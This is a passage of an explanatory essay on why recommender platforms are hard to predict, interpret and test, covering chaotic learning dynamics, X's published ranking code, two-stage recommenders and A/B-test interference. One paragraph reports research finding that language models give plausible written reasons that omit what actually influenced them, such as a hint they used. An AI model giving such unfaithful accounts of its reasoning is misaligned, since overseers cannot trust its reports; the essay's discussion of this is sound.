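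People don't always learn to play an equilibrium either. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that laboratory players moved in persistent cycles, while equilibrium play would be completely random. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested a game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others, and the groups still cycled. They attribute the cycles to the players' attempts to out-think one another. Such cycles are easier to forecast than chaos, but an equilibrium model would have missed them.

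### Predictions that change their own targets

A recommender's predictions change the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, when heavy traffic is forecast on one road, drivers take another, which makes the forecast wrong. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data its own use produces.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several models that predict the same outcome. Each model i has an influence λᵢ on the outcome, and their total influence is L. Higher predictions lower the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off the road. After each round, every model updates at learning rate η to reduce its error on the latest data.

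They prove that, with the influences fixed and under some technical conditions, the models converge to the performatively stable point if all the learning rates are small enough. But they also prove that for any fixed learning rate the models share, however small, the system is chaotic when total influence is above a certain level. Each new model adds to the total influence, so if models keep joining, a smaller learning rate only delays the chaos.

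In their numerical example, each model divides a total weight of 1 between two features. If all the models start with the same weight p on the first feature, they stay identical, and the whole system reduces to one equation:

p(t+1) = p(t) / [p(t) + (1 − p(t))·e^(k·(p(t) − 0.7))], with k = 20·η·(1 + L)

The stable point is 0.7, and each step moves p back toward it. The number k determines the size of each correction. If a correction is too large, p overshoots 0.7 and the next step has to move it back. After a small disturbance, p returns to 0.7 only if k is below 2/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an influence of 1 for each model, p settles when there are eight models but not when there are nine.

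The table compares total influences of 4 and 14, with two nearly identical starting points for each. In Piliouras and Yu's simulations, the dynamics at this learning rate are chaotic when the total influence is 14.

| Step | L = 4, from 0.20 | L = 4, from 0.21 | L = 14, from 0.20 | L = 14, from 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
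| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With L = 4, the difference in starting points disappears almost at once. With L = 14, it grows from 0.01 to about 0.15 in nine steps, or roughly 35% per step. If that rate held, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about eight steps.

The feedback in this example is negative, since every correction points towards 0.7. Negative feedback usually steadies a system, but here it destabilises the system because the models all overcorrect at the same time. Creators could also overcorrect if they all moved into a neglected topic, found it crowded and all left. A recommender that strengthens the tastes it predicts, as in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, has positive feedback, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

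The proof of chaos also assumes that every model starts from the same point and learns at the same rate. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions for a related problem. A large population chooses repeatedly between two options, such as two roads, and each option gets worse as more people choose it. People differ in their starting habits and in how fast they learn. If everyone learns slowly, the population settles. If everyone learns fast enough and the two options aren't equally good when equally crowded, the system is chaotic despite the differences between people.

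Both papers prove Li-Yorke chaos, which means that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. This set need not include most starting points, so the theorems are weaker than the word "chaos" may suggest.

### The same songs and different hits

Small differences can also matter in a system that does settle, if they determine where it settles. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided visitors to a music site among several parallel "worlds". Every world offered the same songs, and visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each one. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

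Quality still affected popularity. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, write that in this and similar experiments, the best items usually end up the most popular and the worst the least popular. Luck matters far more for the items in between. Perfect knowledge of the songs and the listeners' tastes would therefore not have been enough to predict most of the hits, because the outcome also depended on who happened to arrive early and what they chose.

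The music site showed everyone in a world the same download counts. Burghardt and Lerman wanted to know whether personalised recommendations have the same problem. They simulated 4,000 users with fixed tastes and 200 items. Each run began with data on a random 0.1% of all possible user-item pairs. At every step, the recommender showed each user one new item, recorded whether the user chose it, and retrained on all the data so far. They ran the simulation ten times for each setting.

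When the recommender always showed the item it expected the user to like best, an item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. In a simple case where the recommender gives each item one score for all users, everyone gets the same recommendations, and the scores depend on chance in the first few clicks. Exposure bias then keeps items with a bad start from recovering. The instability was worse when users often chose items for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

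In Burghardt and Lerman's model, showing some items at random made popularity more consistent between runs. It also made the recommender more accurate, and users chose more of what they saw. Users in this model have fixed tastes, so a random recommendation can only give the recommender information. But random recommendations led to polarisation in Lin and colleagues' model, where each recommendation could change the user. Burghardt and Lerman write that their model's sensitivity to starting data is reminiscent of chaos, but that nobody has yet tested the connection.

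### Finding the resting point

A forecaster who can't follow the path might try to calculate directly where it ends. For a game, that usually means finding an equilibrium. Galla and Farmer compare noughts and crosses, where children soon discover that good play leads to a draw, with chess, whose equilibrium remains unknown.

An equilibrium is useful as a forecast only if somebody can calculate it and the players reach it, and both conditions can fail. Sanders and colleagues note that the best known algorithms for finding an equilibrium need time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, and *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) repeats the point. In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave a theoretical reason for this by proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for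 which nobody knows a fast general method. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this is true even with two players.

We also can't assume that the players will find the equilibrium by themselves. If simple learning rules always led to an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find it just as quickly by imitating the players. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if each player responds to what the others do without knowing what they want, as most creators must. They proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even slowly.

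Twenty years later, Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that letting players know each other's payoffs would not be enough. In some games, every deterministic rule for updating the players' current strategies fails to reach equilibrium from at least some starting points. Their main proof uses unusual borderline games, but their similar result for approximate equilibria covers a wider range of games.

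These results are about the hardest games, and a platform's game may be easy to solve. Suppose 20 creators each choose one of ten topics. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would need about 3,000 years to check all 10²⁰. But in Acharya and colleagues' game of creators and user groups, only the number of creators on each topic matters. That leaves about 10 million cases, and the equilibrium condition is trivial to check in each. Yao and colleagues' model of creators' output has a single equilibrium that several simple learning rules reach. So computational hardness is a reason not to assume equilibrium, but it doesn't show that any particular platform is intractable.

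### Limits, noise and averages

Real growth has limits, because a day has only so many hours. This saturation stops the runaway growth in the two-part example, but it doesn't make the system return to normal. Suppose the links weaken as the departures grow, so that each side responds to tanh(u) or tanh(c), which never exceeds 1. With a = b = 0.5, the pair then settles with users at 0.56 and creators at 0.64, or with both at the corresponding negative values, depending on the direction of the first push. The users' rule alone still doesn't determine which of these two states the system reaches, or whether it leaves normal at all.

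Piliouras and Yu tested whether noise would disrupt the delicate patterns that chaos requires by having the models estimate their errors from small random samples. The stable cases still converged and the chaotic case remained chaotic. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make complex behaviour more common, but they did not test this. Even a stable system can recover slowly from noise if it is close to the threshold. Users alone lose half of a disturbance in one step, but with links of 0.4 the pair takes about 14 steps to do the same, so new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded.

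A stronger objection is that a forecaster who only needed the average could use the equilibrium and ignore the path. Bielawski and colleagues prove that, even when their system is chaotic, the share of people choosing each option averages out over time to its equilibrium value. When all the learners are alike, the paper's equation is the same as the one in the table above, with p as the share who choose the first option. The two chaotic runs look quite different step by step, but p averages 0.69 over steps 0 to 12 in both, close to the equilibrium of 0.70.

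The average leaves out some of what people care about. An advertiser might only need to know that a topic gets 70% of all output on average, but a creator deciding what to film next week needs to know more. Swings also raise the average cost, because crowding adds more cost on bad days than is saved on good ones. With Bielawski and colleagues' cost formula, the average cost per person in the run that starts at 0.20 is about 40% above the cost at equilibrium. Costs also rise in their own simulations once the equilibrium becomes unstable. The theorem covers only the average of the whole population, so any one type of learner may have a long-run average quite different from its equilibrium value.

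A full simulation of users, creators and recommender avoids the problem of knowing only one part. But it needs a rule for how each of them behaves, and a platform's logs often fit several rules, as they did after Alice watched *Scary Movie*. The simulation would continue differently under each one. Errors in the starting data would hardly matter if the simulated system were stable. If it were chaotic, the simulation could still show the range of likely outcomes and their averages, but it could not predict what happens to individual creators and users beyond a limited number of steps.

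## How a platform becomes harder to interpret as components are added

The models in the last section started from known rules. On a real platform, somebody first has to work out the rules, which could mean explaining a model, a pipeline or the whole platform. A model here is a single trained component, such as the network that predicts whether Alice will reply to a post. A pipeline is the sequence of models, filters and hand-set rules that turns millions of posts into one feed. The platform is the pipeline together with the users and creators who react to it.

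### One post at three levels

Suppose a stranger's angry post about a referee appears at the top of Alice's feed on X, just above a holiday photo from a friend she follows. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), lists the weights that X published in August. A like still has a weight of 0.5, compared with 5 for a reply, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow still keep 75% of their score. The scores below use invented probabilities and leave out the other actions that X predicts.

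| | Stranger's post | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice likes it | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that Alice replies | 5% | 1% |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Score with a reply weight of 2.5 | 0.101 | 0.125 |

The model predicts a 5% chance of a reply, perhaps because Alice has replied to similar posts before. But that doesn't explain why the post is on top, since the same model gives the friend's photo ten times the chance of a like. The order depends on the weights, which are outside the model. Halving the reply weight would put the photo first without changing any predictions. The scores also leave out every post that retrieval missed or a filter removed.

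We can't tell from the table whether a lower reply weight would leave Alice with fewer angry posts in six months, because that depends on how the whole platform responds. Authors who write to attract replies might switch to posts whose links people copy and send to friends, an action with a weight of 20. Alice might also reply less, and the model would then retrain on different logs.

People can easily blame the wrong level of a platform for an error. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a finding that X's algorithm mistakes outrage for interest. The model predicts replies, and its predictions may be accurate, because angry people do reply. The mistake may be that whoever set the weights counted a reply as a sign of interest.

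The weights are also hard to interpret without the model, because they multiply the probabilities it predicts. A report has a weight of −234, and some readers of the August code wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a correction the next day. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.02.

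### When good parts make a bad recommender

Parts of a pipeline can also interfere with each other. In a two-stage recommender, several models called nominators each retrieve candidates from their own pool of items, and a ranker then chooses among those candidates. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this interference in which every model follows LinUCB, a rule that is close to optimal for a model working alone. LinUCB picks the item with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it tries unfamiliar items until it has enough data on them.

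There are three items, A, B and C, with average rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. One nominator has only A in its pool, and the other has B and C. The ranker has trained for a long time and its estimates are accurate, while the nominators start with no data. The system can then get stuck:

1. The second nominator puts forward B, because it has no data on B and the bonus is large.
2. The ranker compares B with A and shows the user A, which is better.
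3. Since nobody sees B, no data on it arrives, and its bonus stays large.
4. The second nominator puts forward B again.

If the nominator happens to start with C, the ranker shows C, and the resulting data shrinks C's bonus. With the paper's settings, the uncertainty of an untried item is about 32, and a single trial cuts it to about 1. The nominator therefore moves on to B and gets stuck there instead. Users receive 0.5 per round when they could receive 0.75. The accumulated loss, called regret, is about 250 after 1,000 rounds and 2,500 after 10,000, so the system has stopped improving.

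On its own, the second nominator would have shown B, learned that it was poor and settled on C. A ranker with less training would sometimes have shown B by mistake, which would have ended the deadlock. In the simulations, training the ranker more made the whole system perform worse.

Hron and colleagues fix this by copying the ranker's estimate to a nominator whenever the nominator is less certain than the ranker about the item it nominated, which takes three extra lines of code. They concede that the extreme case may be rare in practice. It also can't happen if all the models use the same features and start with the same data, because the two stages then behave exactly like a single stage.

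*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) compares one-stage and two-stage recommenders on synthetic and Amazon data. In the synthetic test, rewards followed a linear rule, and the researchers measured regret after 1,000 rounds. The Amazon test ran for 5,000 rounds. The recommender earned a reward when it matched a product review to a correct category, and about 11% of the possible choices earned one. The ranker could use all the features, but the nominators could use only some.

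The two-stage systems did much better than one-stage systems that had the nominators' limited features. On the Amazon data, they improved with more nominators. Most of the regret came from the nominators failing to put forward a good item when there were few of them, and from the ranker's choices when there were many. Even bad nominators can find a good item between them. If ten nominators guess at random from separate pools, and one item in ten is good, the chance that at least one of them finds a good item is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So testing the nominators alone could make the system look either better or worse than it is.

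The engineers also have to decide what data each nominator learns from. Suppose A, B and C now have rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in the same two pools. With the nominators' limited features, A looks like the exact opposite of C, so any reward from A counts as evidence against C. If the second nominator trains on data about all three items, its estimate for C is

(1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

In this example, a nominator trained on all items estimates B's value at 0.5 and puts B forward, so the ranker cannot choose C. If the nominator trains only on its own pool, it estimates C correctly and puts C forward. In another example, with four items, training only on its own pool leads a nominator to put forward an item worth 0.17 instead of one worth 1, while training on all items gives the right answer. Hron and colleagues prove that neither method is sure to beat random recommendations, even with unlimited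 data.

Inspecting the ranker might not reveal any of this. The same paper proves that a suitable performance guarantee for a ranker working alone still holds when nominators choose its candidates, so such a ranker still chooses well among the candidates it receives, even when the list is bad.

The proposed remedy is a mixture of experts. The engineers train all the nominators together with a gate, which learns how much weight to give each nominator for each user and item. This lets the nominators specialise. With 10 or 20 nominators on the Amazon data, this beat a random division of the items in most settings. It could do worse when there was little training data or the item embeddings were large. Hron and colleagues couldn't test it on a production system because they had no access to one. The remedy also makes the parts depend more on each other, so nobody can explain what a nominator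 contributes without explaining the gate.

### Connections missing from the diagram

The engineers of a two-stage recommender know that the ranker depends on the nominators, but components can also be connected in ways that nobody planned. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn about such connections in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is software engineers' term for shortcuts that save time now but take more time in maintenance later.

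Sculley and colleagues warn that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter the weights of all the others. For example, suppose a model predicts watch time from an author's follower count and recent views. The two always rise and fall together, and each has a weight of 0.5. If the follower count goes missing and the team retrains the model, recent views will have a weight of 1. Someone comparing the weights might conclude that views now matter twice as much to users, although users haven't changed.

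An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the team that runs the model knowing about it. Suppose a notifications team sends an alert whenever the ranker predicts at least a 5% chance of a reply. The ranking team then recalibrates the model, and every prediction halves. The feed stays in the same order, so the ranking team's tests pass, but many of the alerts stop.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems change each other's data without any direct link. One model might choose which videos to show while another chooses their thumbnails. A better thumbnail gets a video more clicks, so the first model learns to show that video more often, and the thumbnail model then gets more data on it. Neither model takes the other's output as input, so a diagram of the software would show no loop.

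There isn't much public evidence of how often these problems occur today, but published code contains shared parts where they could arise. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) found references to one proprietary embedding throughout Twitter's code. X's May 2026 release includes a service called Grox, whose classifiers and embeddings are used to detect spam, categorize posts and enforce X's rules. An update to a shared part could affect several teams at once, but finding out whether this has happened would require a company's internal incident reports.

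### When explanations become hard to compute

An explanation may take too long to compute even when every part and connection is visible. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They call a model interpretable if a computer can generate explanations of its decisions efficiently, whether or not a person would find those explanations helpful.

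A creator might ask, for instance, for the smallest change that would get a post into the feed. Suppose the post has four features that she can switch on or off, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points. One linear model accepts the post if the total is at least 17, and another if it is at most 17. Either model is easy to satisfy alone. If both have to accept the post, the total must be exactly 17, and she has to search through the combinations of features. None of the 16 combinations works here, and with 50 features there would be about a quadrillion combinations.

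This is the subset-sum problem, and no known method solves every case quickly when the numbers can be very long. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that two linear models are enough to make some explanations intractable, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do. Decision trees, which decide through a series of yes-or-no questions, behave differently.

| Question | One tree | A small, fixed number of trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
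|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard with two |
| What is the smallest change that could reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard with two |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Hard | Fast | Hard with five |

The work needed to explain an ensemble of trees grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. With 100 leaves each, three trees need about a million steps and ten need about 10²⁰. Making the trees smaller does not solve the problem if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

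Neural networks are the exception, because a computer can efficiently rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network. Explaining the ensemble is therefore in the same class of difficulty as explaining a single network, so adding a component doesn't always move a system into a harder class. But a single network is already hard to explain, so merging several networks into one does not by itself make explanations easy to compute.

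These results describe the worst cases, and many real questions may be easier. They also cover models that vote, so they apply only loosely to a pipeline in which one model filters the input of the next. They don't cover how users and creators react.

### What X published

X's code releases show how much an outsider can learn about a real pipeline.

| | 2023 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
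| Score | Formula with some weights | Formula without weights | Formula with working weights |
| Ranking model | Partial code, without the trained parameters | A small pre-trained version | Training and serving code, with synthetic data |
| Moderation | Some rules and labels, with much of the code missing | Content classifiers | Filters, labels and spam scoring, without the Grok systems that predict rule violations |

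Some readers drew false conclusions from the 2023 code. As Messing explains, people claimed that Twitter was ranking posts about Ukraine lower, but the code they cited belonged to Spaces, its audio chat product. Others mistook a search tool's settings for the feed's weights. Both groups had read the code correctly but were wrong about its place in the pipeline. Messing adds that an outsider would need the features, parameters and data to understand the algorithm, and would probably still have to audit the running system.

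X published a new version of its algorithm's source code in January 2026, built around a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes for developers. A month later, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported researchers' view that the code didn't offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

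The August release addressed part of that criticism. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X held back the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers couldn't use them to avoid detection. Outsiders can now train the ranking model themselves, but a model trained on synthetic data differs from the one X trained on its users' behaviour.

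In May, X also announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its system. A hand-engineered feature is an input a person designed, such as the number of replies an author received in the past hour. The transformer now works from a user's history of likes, replies and other actions. X argues this makes its data pipelines and serving systems much simpler.

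Simpler software doesn't necessarily behave in ways that are easier to interpret. Messing found that in 2023 Twitter's code could double a paying subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among people who did. Anyone could read that rule, object to it and check whether Twitter had removed it. If there were no such rule but subscribers' posts attracted more replies, a transformer could learn to favour those posts without any code that mentions subscriptions. To find out, a researcher would have to run the trained model on the same post with different authors and compare the scores.

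Hand-set rules also remain. The August code has fixed weights and a penalty for repeated authors, which can now remove up to three quarters of a post's score. It also moves similar posts apart, even if that puts a lower-scoring post first. Another rule, the New-Author Boost, helps recent posts from small accounts. Antipov reports limits of 1,000 followers, 1,000 views and 24 hours, and a target of about 15th or 16th place in the feed, although some settings differ between experimental groups.

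The boost's effect on the platform is hard to predict, even though the boost itself is easy to read. It might persuade new creators to keep posting, but in Lin and colleagues' model, giving every creator some chance of reaching every user eventually leads to one or two groups.

### Fewer parts, and parts that use words

Platforms could plausibly become easier to interpret. A deadlock between a nominator and a ranker requires two separate learners, so it could not occur in a platform with a single model. Working code also lets researchers run experiments instead of arguing about what the code means. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system before the August release.

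Some companies have gone further and replaced retrieval and ranking with one model. In an end-to-end generative recommender, each video has a code of a few symbols, and the model generates the code of the next video to show, much as a language model generates the next word. Kuaishou reported in 2025 that its system, OneRec, was handling about a quarter of requests on its main app and a lighter version of it. It also reported that time spent rose by about 0.5% on the main app and 1.2% on the lighter one.

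That shows that a single model can do the job in production, but the company's figures did not measure whether anyone can explain the model's choices. With separate stages, an engineer can check the shortlist to see whether a missing video failed at retrieval or at ranking, but a single model has no shortlist. People still have to decide what to reward, and users and creators still react to the result.

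A recommender that uses a language model could instead keep a written profile of Alice, such as "likes romances, but has had enough of them this month". She could read and correct it, which she can't do with a list of 256 numbers. If the model chose films using only that text, anyone could test whether the profile explains the recommendations by changing a sentence and seeing whether they changed.

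An explanation that the model writes after making its choice is less trustworthy. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason in writing, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a recommender's written reasons would need the same kind of test.

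According to ETV Bharat, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, introduced the August release with three questions he wanted the public to be able to answer. One was "Am I shadowbanned?", meaning whether X is secretly limiting a user's reach. A new tool lets some users download the labels X applied to their accounts and posts in the past month. For now, it is available to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times that month. These users can check for a label, but if one of the withheld Grok systems led to it, they can't rerun that system to find out why.

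"Why am I seeing this post?" is harder to answer because it depends on the trained parameters and the user's history as well as the code. The remaining question, "Is X fair?", is about the platform. A pipeline that applies the same rules to everyone can still give two groups of creators very different reach if users respond to them differently, and the recommender then learns from those responses.

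## Why tests on a live platform can mislead

When nobody can work out from the code how a platform will behave, companies can change something and see what happens. They do this constantly with A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two groups, give the treatment group a new version of the recommender, leave the control group with the old one and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference larger than chance would produce should come from the new version.

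This reasoning holds only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group's results. Drug trials usually meet that condition, because one patient's pill doesn't lower another patient's blood pressure. On a recommendation platform, both groups watch the same creators, and the two versions of the recommender often learn from the same data, so one group's treatment can affect the other group's results. Statisticians call this interference.

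### The part of the effect that cancels out

Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in an average feed are angry, and a platform tests a ranking that gives replies less weight. The new ranking directly removes 4 angry posts per 100 from the feed of anyone who has it. Creators also notice that angry posts get less attention. If everyone had the new ranking, creators would change their posts enough to remove another 10. Assume that their response is proportional to the share of users who have the new ranking. The table shows angry posts per 100.

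| Share of users with the new ranking | Control group | Treatment group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | – |
| 1% | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Everyone | – | 16 | – |

Giving the new ranking to everyone removes 14 angry posts, but the test estimates a reduction of only 4. The creators' response affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's result from the other's. Adding more users makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 14.

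The effect that the test misses can also have the opposite sign. In the model of creators' output described earlier, more accurate matching pleases users but leads creators to make less. If better matching raises satisfaction by 4 points and the smaller supply later lowers it by 10, the test shows a gain of 4 points, but the full launch produces a loss of 6.

In the 50% test, the control group's feeds went from 30 angry posts to 25, so a comparison over time would detect some of the effect that the test misses. But the end of an election campaign could cause the same fall. Users who try to train the recommender may also change their behaviour when they hear about a new ranking, and a secret test can't measure that change.

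### Algorithms that learn from each other

Interference can also come from the training data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when two algorithms in a test learn from data generated by each other's users. They want a test to include the feedback between an algorithm and its own data, which will continue after launch, but not the feedback between the two algorithms.

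In their model, a user's result depends on the algorithm's own quality, the size of the catalogue and the data that other users generate. Suppose one algorithm explores by showing unfamiliar videos, and a cautious one sticks to proven videos. Without any data from other users, the exploring algorithm scores 10 and the cautious one scores 12. A full set of data from the exploring algorithm adds 6 points to either algorithm's score, while a full set from the cautious one adds 2.

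| Arrangement | Explorer | Cautious algorithm | Explorer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs alone on the whole platform | 16 | 14 | +2 |
| Ordinary test, shared data | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Each learns only from its own half of users | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Similar users grouped together, a quarter of useful data from other groups | 15.5 | 14.5 | +1 |

The ordinary test picks the wrong winner. Both algorithms get the same mixed data, worth 4 points, so the cautious one benefits from the other's exploration without giving up any points to explore. If the company then launches the cautious algorithm everywhere, it no longer gets the explorer's data and its score drops from 16 to 14.

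The third row is a data-diverted experiment, in which each algorithm trains only on its own group's behaviour. This stops the free-riding, but each algorithm has half as much data, and the explorer loses more from that than the other algorithm does. The problem gets worse if one group is much smaller. A platform can avoid this imbalance by comparing two small groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but both algorithms then have even less data.

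The last row is a cluster-randomised experiment. The platform groups users with similar tastes and assigns each whole group to one algorithm, so most of the data relevant to a user comes from people with the same algorithm. Brennan and colleagues also study a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, which splits both users and items into treatment and control groups and shows users only the items in their own group. Each algorithm then has a smaller catalogue as well as less data, which adds another bias if one algorithm depends more than the other on a large catalogue.

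The simulations of these designs used 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items arriving in each of 100 periods. They compared four recommenders, of which one knew users' tastes, one chose at random and two used the behaviour of similar users or the similarity of items. The ordinary test was biased in most cases. In the worst cases, it overstated the rate at which users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

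All three alternatives reduced the bias in the main comparison. Splitting both users and items worked best and clustering least well, although the order depended on the algorithms and on how neatly users' tastes fell into groups. Clustering had the advantage of not adding a new bias in the opposite direction.

Randomizing by cluster makes a test less precise. By Brennan and colleagues' rough formula, the random error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so a test on a million users in 100 clusters would have 100 times the error of an ordinary test. That is close to a worst case, because the formula assumes everyone in a cluster behaves identically, but a company looking for a gain of half a percent can't tolerate much extra error.

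Brennan and colleagues also looked for symbiosis bias on a large recommender with millions of users. Countries making up a quarter of the traffic got a recommender that boosted recently published content. Among the control countries, those whose viewing overlapped more with treated countries also watched more of the new content, as one would expect if the shared model learned from the treated countries' data which new videos were good. Overlap made almost no difference among treated countries. The researchers caution that this comparison of countries before and during the test isn't rigorous proof.

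### When creators are the ones in the test

A platform can assign creators instead of users to the test groups, but creators compete for the same places in the feed. Suppose two equal groups of creators get 50 views each. The platform boosts one group, and the split becomes 60 to 40. The test measures a gain of 20 views, but if everyone got the boost, both groups would be back at 50. Interference here creates an apparent effect that would vanish at launch, whereas in the example of angry posts it hid most of a real effect.

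Brennan and colleagues describe one remedy, called counterfactual interleaving. Both versions of the algorithm rank the items, and the platform merges the two lists so as to limit how much one group of creators displaces the other. This doesn't work if the platform recommends only one item at a time. For a video platform, Ruohan Zhan and colleagues proposed modeling how items compete to be recommended and using the scores from both algorithms to correct the estimate.

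These methods address competition for places, but creators may also need months to change what they make. It would help to divide the platform more completely, by assigning creators rather than single items to separate halves. Creators in the treated half would then face only the new ranking, and given enough time, the test on angry posts would correctly show 16 in one half and 30 in the other. However, users would lose access to half of all creators, possibly including their friends. A test by country is less disruptive and captures the response of creators whose audience is mostly in one country, but it misses much of the response of those with viewers everywhere.

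### Scores from old data

Live tests are slow and can annoy users, so engineers usually begin offline by hiding part of an old log and checking how well each recommender predicts it. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They used their software package, RecLab, to run eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The users and their ratings were simulated, although one environment took its starting values from MovieLens.

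The two offline scores were root mean square error and normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Root mean square error measures how far predicted ratings are from actual ones, with larger mistakes counting more heavily. nDCG measures whether the items a user rates highly are near the top of the list. Recommenders that did better on either score tended to get higher average ratings for the items they recommended once they were running. Beyond a certain point, though, better offline scores came with only small improvements in those ratings.

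One exception was TopPop, a recommender that shows everyone the items with the highest average rating. Its nDCG was close to that of random recommendations, but its live ratings were much higher in an environment where users came to like topics they saw often. Average interest in each topic started at around 3 out of 5 and ended above 4.5 for two topics. When Krauth and colleagues kept tastes fixed, TopPop did no better than random choice. It had succeeded by changing users' tastes, which no score based on old ratings could have predicted. The same changes in taste made another recommender, CF-NADE, perform worse.

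AutoRec, a neural network, was barely better than random at the first step, but it caught up with the best recommenders after training on ratings of its own recommendations. An offline test can't include those ratings because they don't exist until AutoRec makes the recommendations.

Conditions in these simulations were more favorable than on a real platform, because Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings at random, avoiding the exposure bias of a real log. Suppose Alice would enjoy ten films, and the old recommender showed her four of them. Recommender A now suggests those four and one film she wouldn't like. Recommender B suggests five of the six she never saw. An offline test that counts only films Alice watched would give A 4 out of 5 and B 0. If both lists were new to her, she would enjoy 4 of A's films and all 5 of B's.

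This may help explain why *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that the usual offline scores often correlate poorly with the live results that matter. Other methods use the log to estimate what a different recommender would have achieved, but according to the paper, their guarantees depend on assumptions that real platforms can't satisfy.

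Counting clicks from logs can also overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The log records the click as coming from the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates published between 2006 and 2013 put recommenders' share of a site's activity at roughly 10–30%, but they counted clicks this way, so they were probably too high.

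### Automated accounts and real users

Researchers outside a company can't run its A/B tests, so many audit the recommender with automated accounts. A bot watches some videos, follows the recommendations by a fixed rule and records what appears. Several audits of YouTube in the early 2020s found that such bots got increasingly partisan or conspiratorial recommendations. But studies of real users' browsing found that people mostly reached extreme videos by other routes, such as links from other websites.

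*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation based on a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics from Far Left to Far Right. Each user valued some topics more than others, and the extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender showed each user items that similar users had consumed, 20 at a time.

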